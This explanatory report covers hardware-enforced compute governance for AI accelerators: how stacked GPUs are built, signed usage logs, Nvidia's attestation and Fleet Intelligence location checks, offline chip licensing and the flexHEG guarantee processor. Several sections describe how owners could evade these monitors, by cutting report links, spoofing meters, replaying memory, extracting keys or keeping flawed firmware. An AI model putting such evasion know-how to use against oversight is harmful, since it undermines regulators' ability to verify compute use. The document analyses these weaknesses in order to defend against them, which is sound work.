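# Hardware-enforced compute governance on 3D-stacked AI accelerators

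## How stacked AI accelerators are built and what usage reporting needs

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the computers that train and run it. It focuses on hardware because advanced chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can produce, whereas anyone who holds a dataset or an algorithm can copy it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

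Hardware-enforced compute governance would put part of that oversight into the chip. A circuit inside the accelerator (a processor specialised for AI work, with its memory in the same package) would measure how much the chip computes and sign the measurement with a secret key. An outside party, such as a regulator or a rival state, would receive the result. The most ambitious design is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose locking each AI chip into a tamper-proof enclosure with an openly auditable "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and everything outside the enclosure, and could check compliance with whatever rules the parties have agreed on. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

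How much of this engineers could build depends on the accelerator's physical structure. A current accelerator contains well over a hundred pieces of silicon, some side by side and some stacked, and any monitor has to go in, on or between particular pieces.

### Inside one package

The Instinct MI455X, which AMD described in a 2026 white paper, is a good example because its package uses nearly every technique that matters here. Twelve dies, which are small rectangles of silicon cut from a wafer, sit at the centre of the package. Eight do the arithmetic. Two "fabric and cache" dies hold 192 MB of fast working memory and carry data between the other dies, and two input/output dies handle the package's external links.

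Twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) surround these dies. Each stack consists of dies of DRAM, the dense and fairly cheap memory that ordinary computers also use, on top of a base die that carries data between the DRAM and the processor. Memory makers now build base dies in increasingly capable logic processes. Signals and power travel through the stack along through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical connections that pass through the body of a die. AMD's 432 GB is 36 GB per stack, which normally takes twelve DRAM dies plus the base die. This brings the package to about 168 pieces of silicon.

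Memory has to sit this close to the processor because HBM gets its speed from using very many data lines, each running at a moderate rate. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than a thousand wires between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, the previous generation. HBM4 doubles the data lines from 1,024 to 2,048. No circuit board can route that many wires in so little space, so the dies sit on an interposer, a layer of silicon or composite material that carries the fine wiring between them. Patel and colleagues also point out that memory can occupy only two sides of the processor, since the other two serve the links that leave the package. A monitor that needed its own strip of edge would compete with memory or networking for it.

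The interposer sits on a package substrate, and the finished package sits on a board. In AMD's Helios rack, each tray holds four GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator), one ordinary CPU, network cards and a management module. The management module has its own Ethernet port for secure configuration and monitoring. Eighteen trays make a rack of 72 GPUs. Twelve switches connect each GPU to all the others, and separate network cards connect the rack to the rest of the data center.

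Data move at very different speeds on these paths, according to the makers' figures for the MI455X and NVIDIA's competing Rubin GPU.

| Path | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to its HBM | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| GPU to GPU within the rack | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| GPU to the wider network | 0.6 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| GPU to host CPU | 0.256 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s, shared by two GPUs |

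A monitor at Rubin's network port would handle about a fortieth as much traffic as passes between the processor and its memory, and it would miss any traffic that stays inside the package.

A memory stack's bandwidth in bytes per second is the number of data lines times the bits per second on each, divided by eight. Samsung (2026) ships HBM4 that runs steadily at 11.7 gigabits per second per line and can reach 13, which gives the company's maximum of 3.3 TB/s per stack. Its twelve-layer stacks hold 24 to 36 GB, and it plans sixteen-layer stacks that hold 48 GB. Micron (2026) quotes more than 2.8 TB/s for the 36 GB stack it makes for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and has sent customers samples of a 48 GB version.

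Neither GPU runs its memory that fast. Rubin's 288 GB amounts to eight such stacks running at 2.4 TB/s each, and AMD's twelve stacks run at about 1.9 TB/s each. Nvidia had aimed for 22 TB/s per GPU, a figure many older pages still give. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that memory suppliers were having trouble reaching the line speeds Nvidia wanted.

### Side by side, or on top of each other

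Dies can be placed side by side on an interposer, which is called 2.5D integration, or stacked on top of each other, which is called 3D integration. AMD's MI455X uses both. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, four compute dies sit on top of each fabric and cache die. Each of these lower dies connects sideways to six HBM stacks through CoWoS-L, a 2.5D packaging technology from the chip manufacturer TSMC. Each HBM stack is itself a 3D structure inside the 2.5D package. A fully 3D accelerator would put the memory on top of the processor, with no interposer between them.

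Stacking dies shortens the wires between them. *CarbonPATH* (2026) lists more bandwidth per area and less energy per bit as the benefits of stacking, and harder manufacturing, lower yield and more heat problems as the drawbacks. Yield falls further with each added die because each one requires another bonding step that can fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, adding one die ruins about one stack in a hundred, including the good dies in it. Anyone who proposes adding a monitoring die to an HBM stack has to account for that loss, even if the die is tiny.

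The method of joining the dies matters as much as their arrangement. The older method uses micro-bumps, tiny balls of solder between metal pads, while hybrid bonding uses no solder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The manufacturer embeds copper pads in an insulating layer on each surface, polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, cleans and activates them, and aligns them to within a fraction of a micrometre. When the surfaces touch, weak molecular forces make the insulators stick together. Heating then strengthens that bond and joins copper to copper. A particle a few nanometres across can leave a void and spoil the connection.

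In a square grid, the number of connections per area grows with the inverse square of the pitch, the distance from one connection to the next. Vias in HBM stacks lie about 40 micrometres apart, which allows about 625 connections per square millimetre. TSMC's bump-based stacking goes down to 16 micrometres, or about 3,900 per square millimetre. Its bumpless version, in production at 6 micrometres according to SemiWiki's *TSMC Brings Packaging Center Stage with Silicon*, allows nearly 28,000. Woychik and colleagues write that bumps must give way to hybrid bonding below about 10 micrometres, and that at the finest pitches the wiring between dies approaches the density of the wiring within one. At that density, a monitor on a separate die could tap almost as many signals as a circuit in the processor.

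HBM makers have been less eager to adopt hybrid bonding. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that talk of using it had moved from HBM4 to the version after it. Hybrid bonding would fit more DRAM layers into a stack of the same height by removing the bumps between them, but HBM does not need the extra connections it provides.

### Heat

All this silicon sits on a very strong heater. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2.3 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, from an unofficial source, and a projected 1.7 kilowatts for the MI455X. One formula covers the basic relation between power and temperature:

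$$\Delta T = P \times R$$

A chip's temperature rise above its coolant equals its power times the thermal resistance between them. If a Rubin GPU dissipates 2,300 watts and may run at most 50 degrees above its coolant (the 50 is an illustrative assumption), the whole path from silicon to coolant can have a resistance of no more than about 0.022 degrees per watt. At that resistance, a monitor that draws one watt would warm the package by a negligible fiftieth of a degree.

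That sum is misleading here because it treats the package as one lump. Texas Instruments' *Semiconductor and IC Package Thermal Metrics* (2003) calls the standard resistance figure for a chip package the most often misused of all thermal metrics, since it describes a package on one particular test board. In a stack, each die has its own resistance to the coolant. If a small die deep in the stack had a resistance of 3 degrees per watt, again an invented number, the same one-watt monitor would heat itself by 3 degrees, in addition to any heating from neighbouring dies.

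Barua, Udoy and Aziz (2026), in *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs*, explain why a buried die is harder to cool. Its heat has to cross other dies to reach the cooler, and each boundary adds resistance, even where the surfaces are clean, because the vibrations that carry heat do not pass fully from one material into another. In a short stack, these boundaries can add more resistance than the silicon does. The neighbouring dies also produce heat. Barua and colleagues cite work on an HBM–GPU module in which heat from the GPU could become the main cause of thermal stress in the memory, and DRAM tolerates less heat than logic does. Warmer transistors also leak more current, which heats them further.

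Side-by-side packages avoid the worst of this, though heat still spreads between neighbours through the interposer and the lid. Hybrid bonding should help stacks somewhat, since it replaces solder and the filler around it with a thin layer of copper and insulator. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) notes that the benefit may shrink as the copper pads get smaller. The paper reports no temperatures for whole accelerators, so it does not show how large the gain would be in a real package.

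### Measure, record, sign, deliver

Usage reporting means producing trustworthy records of what a chip has done, and it takes four steps. First, a circuit measures activity, such as operations completed, bytes moved or power drawn. The chip then records the result in memory that survives a loss of power and signs the record with a key unique to that device. Finally, the record has to reach a verifier, the party that wants to know how the chip was used.

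The last step uses equipment that the chip's owner controls, such as the host CPU and the network. A sound design therefore assumes that the owner can read, delay or discard any message, and aims only to make messages impossible to forge and missing ones detectable. The signing key is stored in the root of trust, a small protected circuit that also starts the device's chain of security checks. AMD's MI455X already has a root of trust.

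A tamper-evident log makes changes to old records show. It relies on a hash function, which condenses any input into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Each record contains its own number, its measurements and the fingerprint of the record before it:

$$h_n = H(n \,\|\, m_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

Here $m_n$ is the set of measurements in record $n$, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bars mean that the pieces are joined end to end. The chip signs each $h_n$ with its device key.

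Suppose an owner wants to hide a night of heavy use and edits record 500 out of 10,000. The fingerprint of record 500 changes, so record 501 no longer matches it, and the owner has to recompute every fingerprint from there on. A laptop could do that in a moment, but each new fingerprint also needs a new signature, and the owner can't sign them without the key, which is inside the chip.

Chaining alone does not protect the end of the log. An owner could delete the last thousand records, or restore the chip's memory to an earlier state and have it log more innocent activity instead. A monotonic counter, a hardware number that can only increase, makes this detectable. If the counter stood at 10,000 before the restoration, it still does afterward, so the next record is numbered 10,001 and the missing thousand leave a gap. The verifier also has to send a new random number with each request and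 check that the signed answer contains it; otherwise the owner could present an old but genuine record as the latest. O'Gara and colleagues list monotonic counters and secure meters among the components that such mechanisms need.

If someone feeds the meter a false signal, the chip will sign the false number and the log will preserve it. The system's security therefore depends on the wires between the meter and the activity it measures, which is one reason the meter's position in the package matters.

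### Why counting is cheap and checking is not

A useful record can be very small. Take one of 256 bytes. A common kind of signature occupies 64 of them and the previous fingerprint 32, while the record number, the time and a device identifier fit in another 32. That leaves 128 bytes, enough for sixteen large counters. One such record a minute comes to

$$256 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \approx 135 \text{ million bytes}$$

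or 135 MB a year. At 19.2 TB/s, a Rubin GPU moves that much through its memory in seven millionths of a second. Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt data center has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and their combined logs for a year would come to 5.4 TB, about 0.3 seconds of memory traffic on one of them. Newer signature schemes that resist quantum computers might make each record ten times larger, and the total would still be trivial.

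This is metering, which counts activity, and it can provide some of the information governments have asked for. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Nvidia's figures for 8-bit training, 40,000 Rubin GPUs at peak speed would perform that many in about 40 hours, though real training runs reach only part of that speed. Each chip would write about 2,400 records in that time, and a verifier could add up the operations. Petrie and colleagues describe how devices could combine their readings into a statement that training stayed below an agreed limit, without disclosing the exact total.

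The same 40,000 chips might have spent those 40 hours answering chatbot requests, and the meters could show the same readings. Telling the two uses apart, or confirming that a particular model ran, requires checking the content of the traffic itself. Patel and colleagues explain that for each new token a language model writes (roughly a word or part of a word), the GPU reads from HBM both the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a growing store of data about the conversation so far.

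A monitor could condense that stream into a fingerprint, which might keep the report as small as before. The circuit would still have to read terabytes every second, and the fingerprint is useful only if the verifier can work out what it should be, for instance by repeating part of the computation. Sampling reduces the load, but keeping even one byte in a million of Rubin's peak memory traffic would produce 19 MB per second, or about 600 TB a year. Checking content also exposes trade secrets to the monitor, which counting operations mostly avoids.

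### What happens when the reports stop

Even if the meter is accurate and the log is sound, the owner can unplug the cable that carries the reports. The verifier then knows only that the reports have stopped, which may mean cheating or a fault; Patel and colleagues note that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centers. Unless missing reports have consequences, reporting is voluntary no matter how good the cryptography is.

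Reporting counts as "hardware-enforced" only if a missing or false report has a consequence. The chip itself can impose a consequence for missing reports. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and a regulator could make each renewal depend on a complete log. Similarly, in the flexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor would block the chip unless it received regular firmware updates, for example every three months. A shorter interval between renewals or updates reduces how long a chip can keep working without reporting, but makes it more likely that a network failure will disable an honest owner's chip.

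False reports are harder to deal with, because a chip has no general way to detect that its own meter has been made to misreport. The consequence has to come from a sensor that detects interference, or from people who compare the log with other evidence, such as the site's electricity use, and inspect the machine.

Which consequence is enough depends on whom the system is meant to restrain. A covert cheat wants to break the rules but keep the benefits of seeming to comply. It might be a company with contracts to lose or a state that has signed a treaty. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone opened it, can be enough against such a cheat if someone inspects it. Even if the hardware can be broken, it works as long as undetected cheating is difficult enough, on enough chips, that the risk outweighs the gain.

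Tamper-evident seals do not deter an owner who is willing to break the rules openly. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorist groups indifferent to punishment and powerful states able to resist it. Once such owners have the chips, they can work on them undisturbed for months, and only hardware that stops working would get in their way. Tamper-responsive designs erase their keys or disable themselves when they detect an intrusion, and the flexHEG version could even blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip. This is much harder to engineer, because the monitor must not fail at all, or must at least be difficult and expensive to defeat, whereas a monitor meant to catch covert cheating can fail as long as the failure is visible.

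These differences determine what to ask about each possible location for a monitor: which data reach it there, whether the owner can route work around it, how much heat it adds and at what depth in the package, and how much bandwidth it takes from the processor. It also matters who makes the monitor, because the GPU designer, the foundry that produces the dies and the memory supplier are often three different companies, possibly in countries that do not trust one another. The remaining question is how tampering would be detected, and by whom.

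## Security processors already on the GPU and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's data center GPUs already contain several parts needed for usage reporting, including a secret key, a processor that can sign messages with it, and counters that record activity. Nvidia built these parts mainly to keep customers' data private in rented data centers and to help programmers find slow code. The chips currently sign a description of their identity and settings, but not a count of the work they have done. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025, adds software that reports where the chips are, and Nvidia is now making it compulsory for some customers.

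### Cores, keys and counters

The main die holds a few small management cores, which run only firmware (built-in low-level software) that Nvidia has signed. A diagram in the slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* shows two of them, the FSP and the GSP, on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The FSP handles secure start-up, and the GSP manages the GPU on behalf of the driver on the host computer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes, lists a third core, SEC2.

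A GPU loads its firmware from a separate memory chip, and an owner could try to replace the contents. Secure boot guards against this by letting the GPU run only firmware with a valid Nvidia signature. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how this protection developed. The V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, the T4 also encrypted it, and Ampere systems added an external microcontroller that could reject revoked versions. On Hopper, the root of trust is on the die itself. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), once the firmware has loaded, hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset.

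Firmware with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because Nvidia also signed the old versions, including any with known flaws. Rollback protection addresses this by storing the lowest version number the device may run in a monotonic counter, which an owner cannot lower.

The private key is stored in fuses, tiny links on the die that can change state only once. Nertney writes that Nvidia burns a different key into each H100 and destroys every other copy during manufacture. Only the chip can then make its signatures, but anyone can check them with the matching public key, which Nvidia keeps.

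The counters are less well protected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND analysis which found that the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic on its external links. All of that would fit in a 256-byte record. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them through ordinary firmware interfaces.

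The management cores are well suited to metering. They already exist, and reading a few counters and signing the totals once a minute would add almost no heat or memory traffic. The counters sit in the units that do the work, so an owner can't route work around them. However, traffic between the processor and its HBM does not pass through the management cores, so they could support metering but not content checking.

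### Confidential computing and the counters

Nvidia's most developed use of these parts is confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from the company that runs the server. The customer works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU shields from the rest of the system. On Hopper GPUs, firewalls also stop the host and other GPUs from reaching the protected part of the GPU's memory. Everything sent between the CPU and GPU is encrypted and passes through a shared memory area called a bounce buffer. If someone alters a message or resends an old one, decryption fails. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt the link directly, without a bounce buffer, if the CPU supports it.

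Most heavy AI work loses little speed. Nertney reports that arithmetic and HBM bandwidth on Hopper match normal operation, while encryption on the CPU limits transfers between the CPU and GPU to about 4 GB/s. A job that constantly exchanges data with the CPU therefore slows down, while one that loads its data once and computes for a long time is barely affected.

Full confidential mode complicates usage reporting because it switches off the GPU's performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what a customer is running. A development mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). A GPU that passes Nvidia's check therefore has no readable counters. This restriction is a choice about firmware and access. A redesigned chip could let only a management core read the counters and release only signed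 totals, which reveal far less than a moment-by-moment trace. Nvidia would still have to decide that regulators may learn something about a tenant's work that the server's owner may not.

### One attestation, from challenge to reply

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about itself. Suppose a company rents an H100 and wants to verify, before sending any data, that the machine contains one and runs approved firmware. The company's software first generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU as a challenge.

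The GPU takes fingerprints, called measurements, of its firmware and selected settings, because measuring every register and all of its memory would be impractical. It adds the random number and signs the result with an attestation key, which it derives again at every full reset. The permanent key in the fuses signs a certificate for the attestation key, so the permanent key can stay out of everyday use. A chain of Nvidia certificates covers the permanent key.

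In Nertney's thirty-step account of the process, the report then goes to a verifier, usually Nvidia's own online service. The service rejects any random number it has already processed for the same device in the past 24 hours. It checks the certificates, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any, and verifies the signature. Then it fetches the reference measurements for that GPU model and driver version and compares them with those in the report. If everything matches, the service returns a signed token with an expiry time. The renting company checks the token and applies its own rules before it lets the GPU handle its data.

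A valid reply shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU's key signed the report after the challenge went out, and that the measured firmware and settings matched the expected ones. It does not show how much the chip has computed, for whom, or in which country. It also does not show that the hardware is intact. If someone tampered with the wires between a counter and the circuit it measures, the firmware's fingerprint would not change and the chip would still pass.

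The process also depends on Nvidia at almost every step. The company issues the certificates, publishes the reference measurements and runs the main verification service. This is reasonable for a cloud customer, who already trusts Nvidia's hardware. But two rival states that wanted to verify a treaty would both have to trust one American company, or persuade it to open its firmware to their inspectors. Nvidia offers local verification for machines with no outside connection, but the local list of revoked certificates can go out of date.

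GPUs that nobody has tampered with sometimes fail attestation, too. On certain Hopper GPUs, technicians can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, and the GPU keeps working without it. NVIDIA explains in an advisory that this repair changes the measurements that attestation checks, so repaired GPUs could fail under some driver versions. If a failed check switched off the chip, a routine repair could have taken working machines out of service.

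### Is the memory encrypted?

Nertney states that Hopper's HBM holds unencrypted data even in confidential mode, because Nvidia considers memory inside the package safe from common physical attack tools "such as interposers". Here an interposer is a probe that an attacker inserts into a connection, not the silicon layer beneath the dies. Such probes are ordinary laboratory equipment for PCIe, the standard link between a GPU and its host, but nobody can plug one into the thousand or so microscopic wires that join an HBM stack to the processor.

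The evidence for Blackwell is indirect. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes cover two Blackwell products, the RTX PRO 6000 and the B200, which uses HBM. They mention encrypted traffic between GPU and memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still relies on the package to protect the B200's memory, but the omission is weak evidence.

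It is less clear whether Rubin encrypts HBM4. Nvidia lists encryption for PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, and NVLink, which connects GPUs to one another, in its description of the platform. The list omits HBM4, but Nvidia does not present the list as complete, so the omission does not prove that HBM4 is unencrypted.

Whether the GPU encrypts its memory traffic affects every monitor that might sit between the processor and its memory. A circuit in an HBM base die could in principle read model weights as they pass if the traffic is unencrypted. If the GPU encrypted it, the same circuit could still count bytes but would need the key to interpret them. The encryption engines would also have to keep up with the memory's full bandwidth.

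### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate where its chips are. Customers would install a software agent on the host server to collect readings from the GPUs. The location estimate would use the chips' confidential-computing features and the communication delay to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's own statement at the time, which Wccftech printed, described an optional service for monitoring the "health, integrity and inventory" of a customer's GPUs and did not mention smuggling.

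Delay can reveal location because no signal travels faster than light. If a server sends a challenge and receives the reply after a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server can be at most

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, from where a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply and make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Real networks are slower than light, which loosens the limit, and so does any time the chip spends on producing its signature. An unexplained 10 milliseconds adds 1,500 km to the possible distance. The verifier therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers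 Brass and Aarne that several dozen would do, at a total cost below $1 million over several years.

Timing the reply is useful only if the chip itself signs it, because otherwise an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen.

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Its open-source agent only reads data, which it sends to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that cryptographic attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For a Hopper fleet, Nvidia has to rely more on what the host software reports.

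Participation has since become less voluntary. Nvidia reportedly began by requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol to get official partner status, which gives them preferred access to its chips. At that stage, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that under the new rule the tool is meant to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products when the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau conducts audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* quoted Nvidia's statement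 that the changes are meant to "combat smuggling and diversion". The company also said that it would check customers' sites after delivery and that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

That is a large deployment for a verification tool, but it equals only two and a half of the 100-megawatt Rubin data centers in Nvidia's example. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the rule and did not explain how it would establish location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over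 AI chip smuggling*. Smugglers have no reason to install the agent, so the tool can help only if somebody compares the chips that report with a list of the chips that should, and then looks for the missing ones.

A GPU's location is also weak evidence of how it is used. A GPU can stay in its approved data center and still train a model for a customer in a country that is not allowed to buy the GPU.

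### From telemetry to a licence

Turning this telemetry into trustworthy usage records would require changes on the GPU. The agent runs on a server that the owner controls, so the owner can alter the agent or the data it receives. A management core would have to read the counters, sign the totals before they reached the host, and keep them in a tamper-evident log. Nvidia could probably do much of this in firmware on recent chips, though it has not announced any such plan. The proposed US Chip Security Act would legally require location checks.

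The records would still not enforce anything by themselves. Today the only pressure on a customer who stops reporting is commercial, since Nvidia can withhold partner status or future chips. Offline licensing would build enforcement into the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The proposal predates flexHEG, whose lead author is also Petrie, and is much simpler.

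A licence in this design is a small file, signed by the regulator, that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence that matches its identity, has a higher serial number than any licence already used, grants a plausible number of cycles, and has a signature that verifies against the regulator's public key, which is part of the signed firmware. If the chip finds one, it permanently records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts work. The allowance falls as the clock runs, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

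In Petrie's example, a chip receives permission to run for 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second. A stolen chip would stop within days, and a regulator could stop a whole data center by not renewing its chips' permission. The scheme is called offline because nobody has to reach the chip over a network.

The chip needs somewhere safe to record which licences it has used. If it kept the record in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory, use a licence, restore the copy and use the licence again. Fuses prevent this because they can't be reset once blown, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At one bit per licence, a hundred bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight years with monthly ones, but monthly licences would let a stolen chip run for up to a month. Petrie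 also describes a version that stores no record. The chip sends the regulator a fresh random number at each start and waits for a signed reply.

Licences can also serve as a crude usage report. Owners might stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests that the regulator demand a signed statement of which licences the chip has used before granting new ones. Each used licence sets an upper limit on the cycles the chip has run. But cycles mostly measure time. A GPU waiting for data uses up its licence about as fast as one at full load, so the regulator can't tell how many operations the chip has performed. To report that, the signed statement would also have to include the operation counters.

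Petrie judged from public documents that the H100 already had the firmware verification, rollback protection and secure permanent memory that the design needs. A rough estimate in the same report was three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Technical difficulty is therefore probably not the main reason Nvidia has not adopted the design. The company rejects the idea, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and arguing that these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). China's cybersecurity regulator has also questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors.

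Nvidia's argument is strongest against secret access. A licensing scheme could be public, and outside experts could test it, as Petrie recommends. Even then, a fault at the licensing authority could halt thousands of legitimate data centers, and a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, which would make forgery harder but would also let any regulator whose signature is essential stop the chips.

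Old firmware is a more practical problem. A smuggler who already has a chip never has to install the update. And if a licensed version has a flaw, an owner can stay on that version and exploit it indefinitely, because rollback protection only prevents downgrades. Petrie suggests tying updates to warranties and to permission to buy more chips, which would work on large cloud companies but hardly at all on smugglers.

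### How Ansari rates these mechanisms

Ansari's April 2026 paper sorts twenty mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, and those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype. The lowest level is "speculative". Several mechanisms get two ratings, depending on the adversary or the version of the mechanism.

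| Mechanism | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and licensing built on existing commercial features | Near-term | The H100 already has a root of trust, secure boot and remote attestation |
| The same, but able to resist a hostile state | Requires R&D | Nvidia built the existing features for cloud security, not for this adversary |
| Proving facts about a workload through confidential computing | Requires R&D | Side-channel attacks and limited support for groups of GPUs |
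| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Location from signal delay, in software | Near-term | Feasible and fairly cheap |

Metering gets a low rating even though the H100 already counts operations. Ansari regards those counters as the cheapest route but the weakest against a determined owner, and suggests them for domestic rules where data centers cooperate. For international agreements, Ansari prefers a guarantee processor in a protected enclosure. Another of Petrie's designs would scatter some 10,000 small security blocks across the die, each able to stop a piece of essential logic. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between eighteen months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another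 four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

One of Ansari's reasons is out of date. Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support several GPUs working together, which would rule out large training runs. By August 2025, Nvidia supported one protected virtual machine using eight Hopper GPUs, although the traffic between them is unencrypted. Rubin extends the protected zone to a full rack of 72 GPUs and encrypts the links. A 40,000-GPU training run would still span more than 550 racks, and a verifier would have to connect their separate attestations. That looks like an engineering problem, smaller than Ansari's rating implies. The rating for metering does not depend on this problem.

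### An owner with physical access

The H100's confidential mode is meant to withstand hostile software and what Nertney calls basic physical attacks, such as a probe on an external link. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, including cutting the power, are explicitly out of scope. These limits make sense in a commercial cloud, where customers who distrust the operator can take their business elsewhere, but compute governance has to treat the chip's owner as a potential attacker.

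Such an owner controls the chip's power, cooling and surroundings, and could try to disrupt its operation, measure its emissions while it runs, or open the package. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, an earlier technology for protected computing on CPUs, whose protections researchers repeatedly bypassed after its release. The wires that feed a meter are also vulnerable. Petrie proposes comparing several meters, such as different clocks on the same chip, and cancelling the rest of the licence if their readings are inconsistent. This makes tampering harder but does not rule it out.

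How much this matters depends on how many chips an attack can reach. A firmware flaw might let owners bypass the controls on every chip that runs it, at almost no cost per chip. A physical attack may need expensive equipment and careful work on each chip, and because every GPU has its own key, extracting one does not expose the others. An owner hiding a training run on thousands of GPUs would therefore have to repeat the attack on each one. But even a single extracted key would let an ordinary computer sign reports as that GPU, and a verifier could not tell them from real ones by checking the signatures, so someone would have to examine the chip.

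## A monitor at the network interface

The security processors on Nvidia's GPUs have closed designs, so anyone who relies on their reports has to trust Nvidia. FlexHEG would make a separate guarantee processor, with a published design, responsible for producing these reports. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed the system, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build it. Petrie and Aarne think a team that had to work without the GPU maker should start with the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server's GPUs to the wider data center network.

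### FlexHEG's design goals

Dalrymple's original idea was stricter than the current proposal. Each chip would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself and never report to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Overview of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains why the proposal was relaxed. A chip can't detect malicious intent, because the computation is the same whether someone uses AI to find software flaws in order to repair them or to exploit them. The original scheme would also need almost flawless hardware and software, and nobody could justify that much trust in a device without years of real use. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who has which chips. In the current proposal, owners can send limited claims about their work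 to others, and automatic enforcement is optional.

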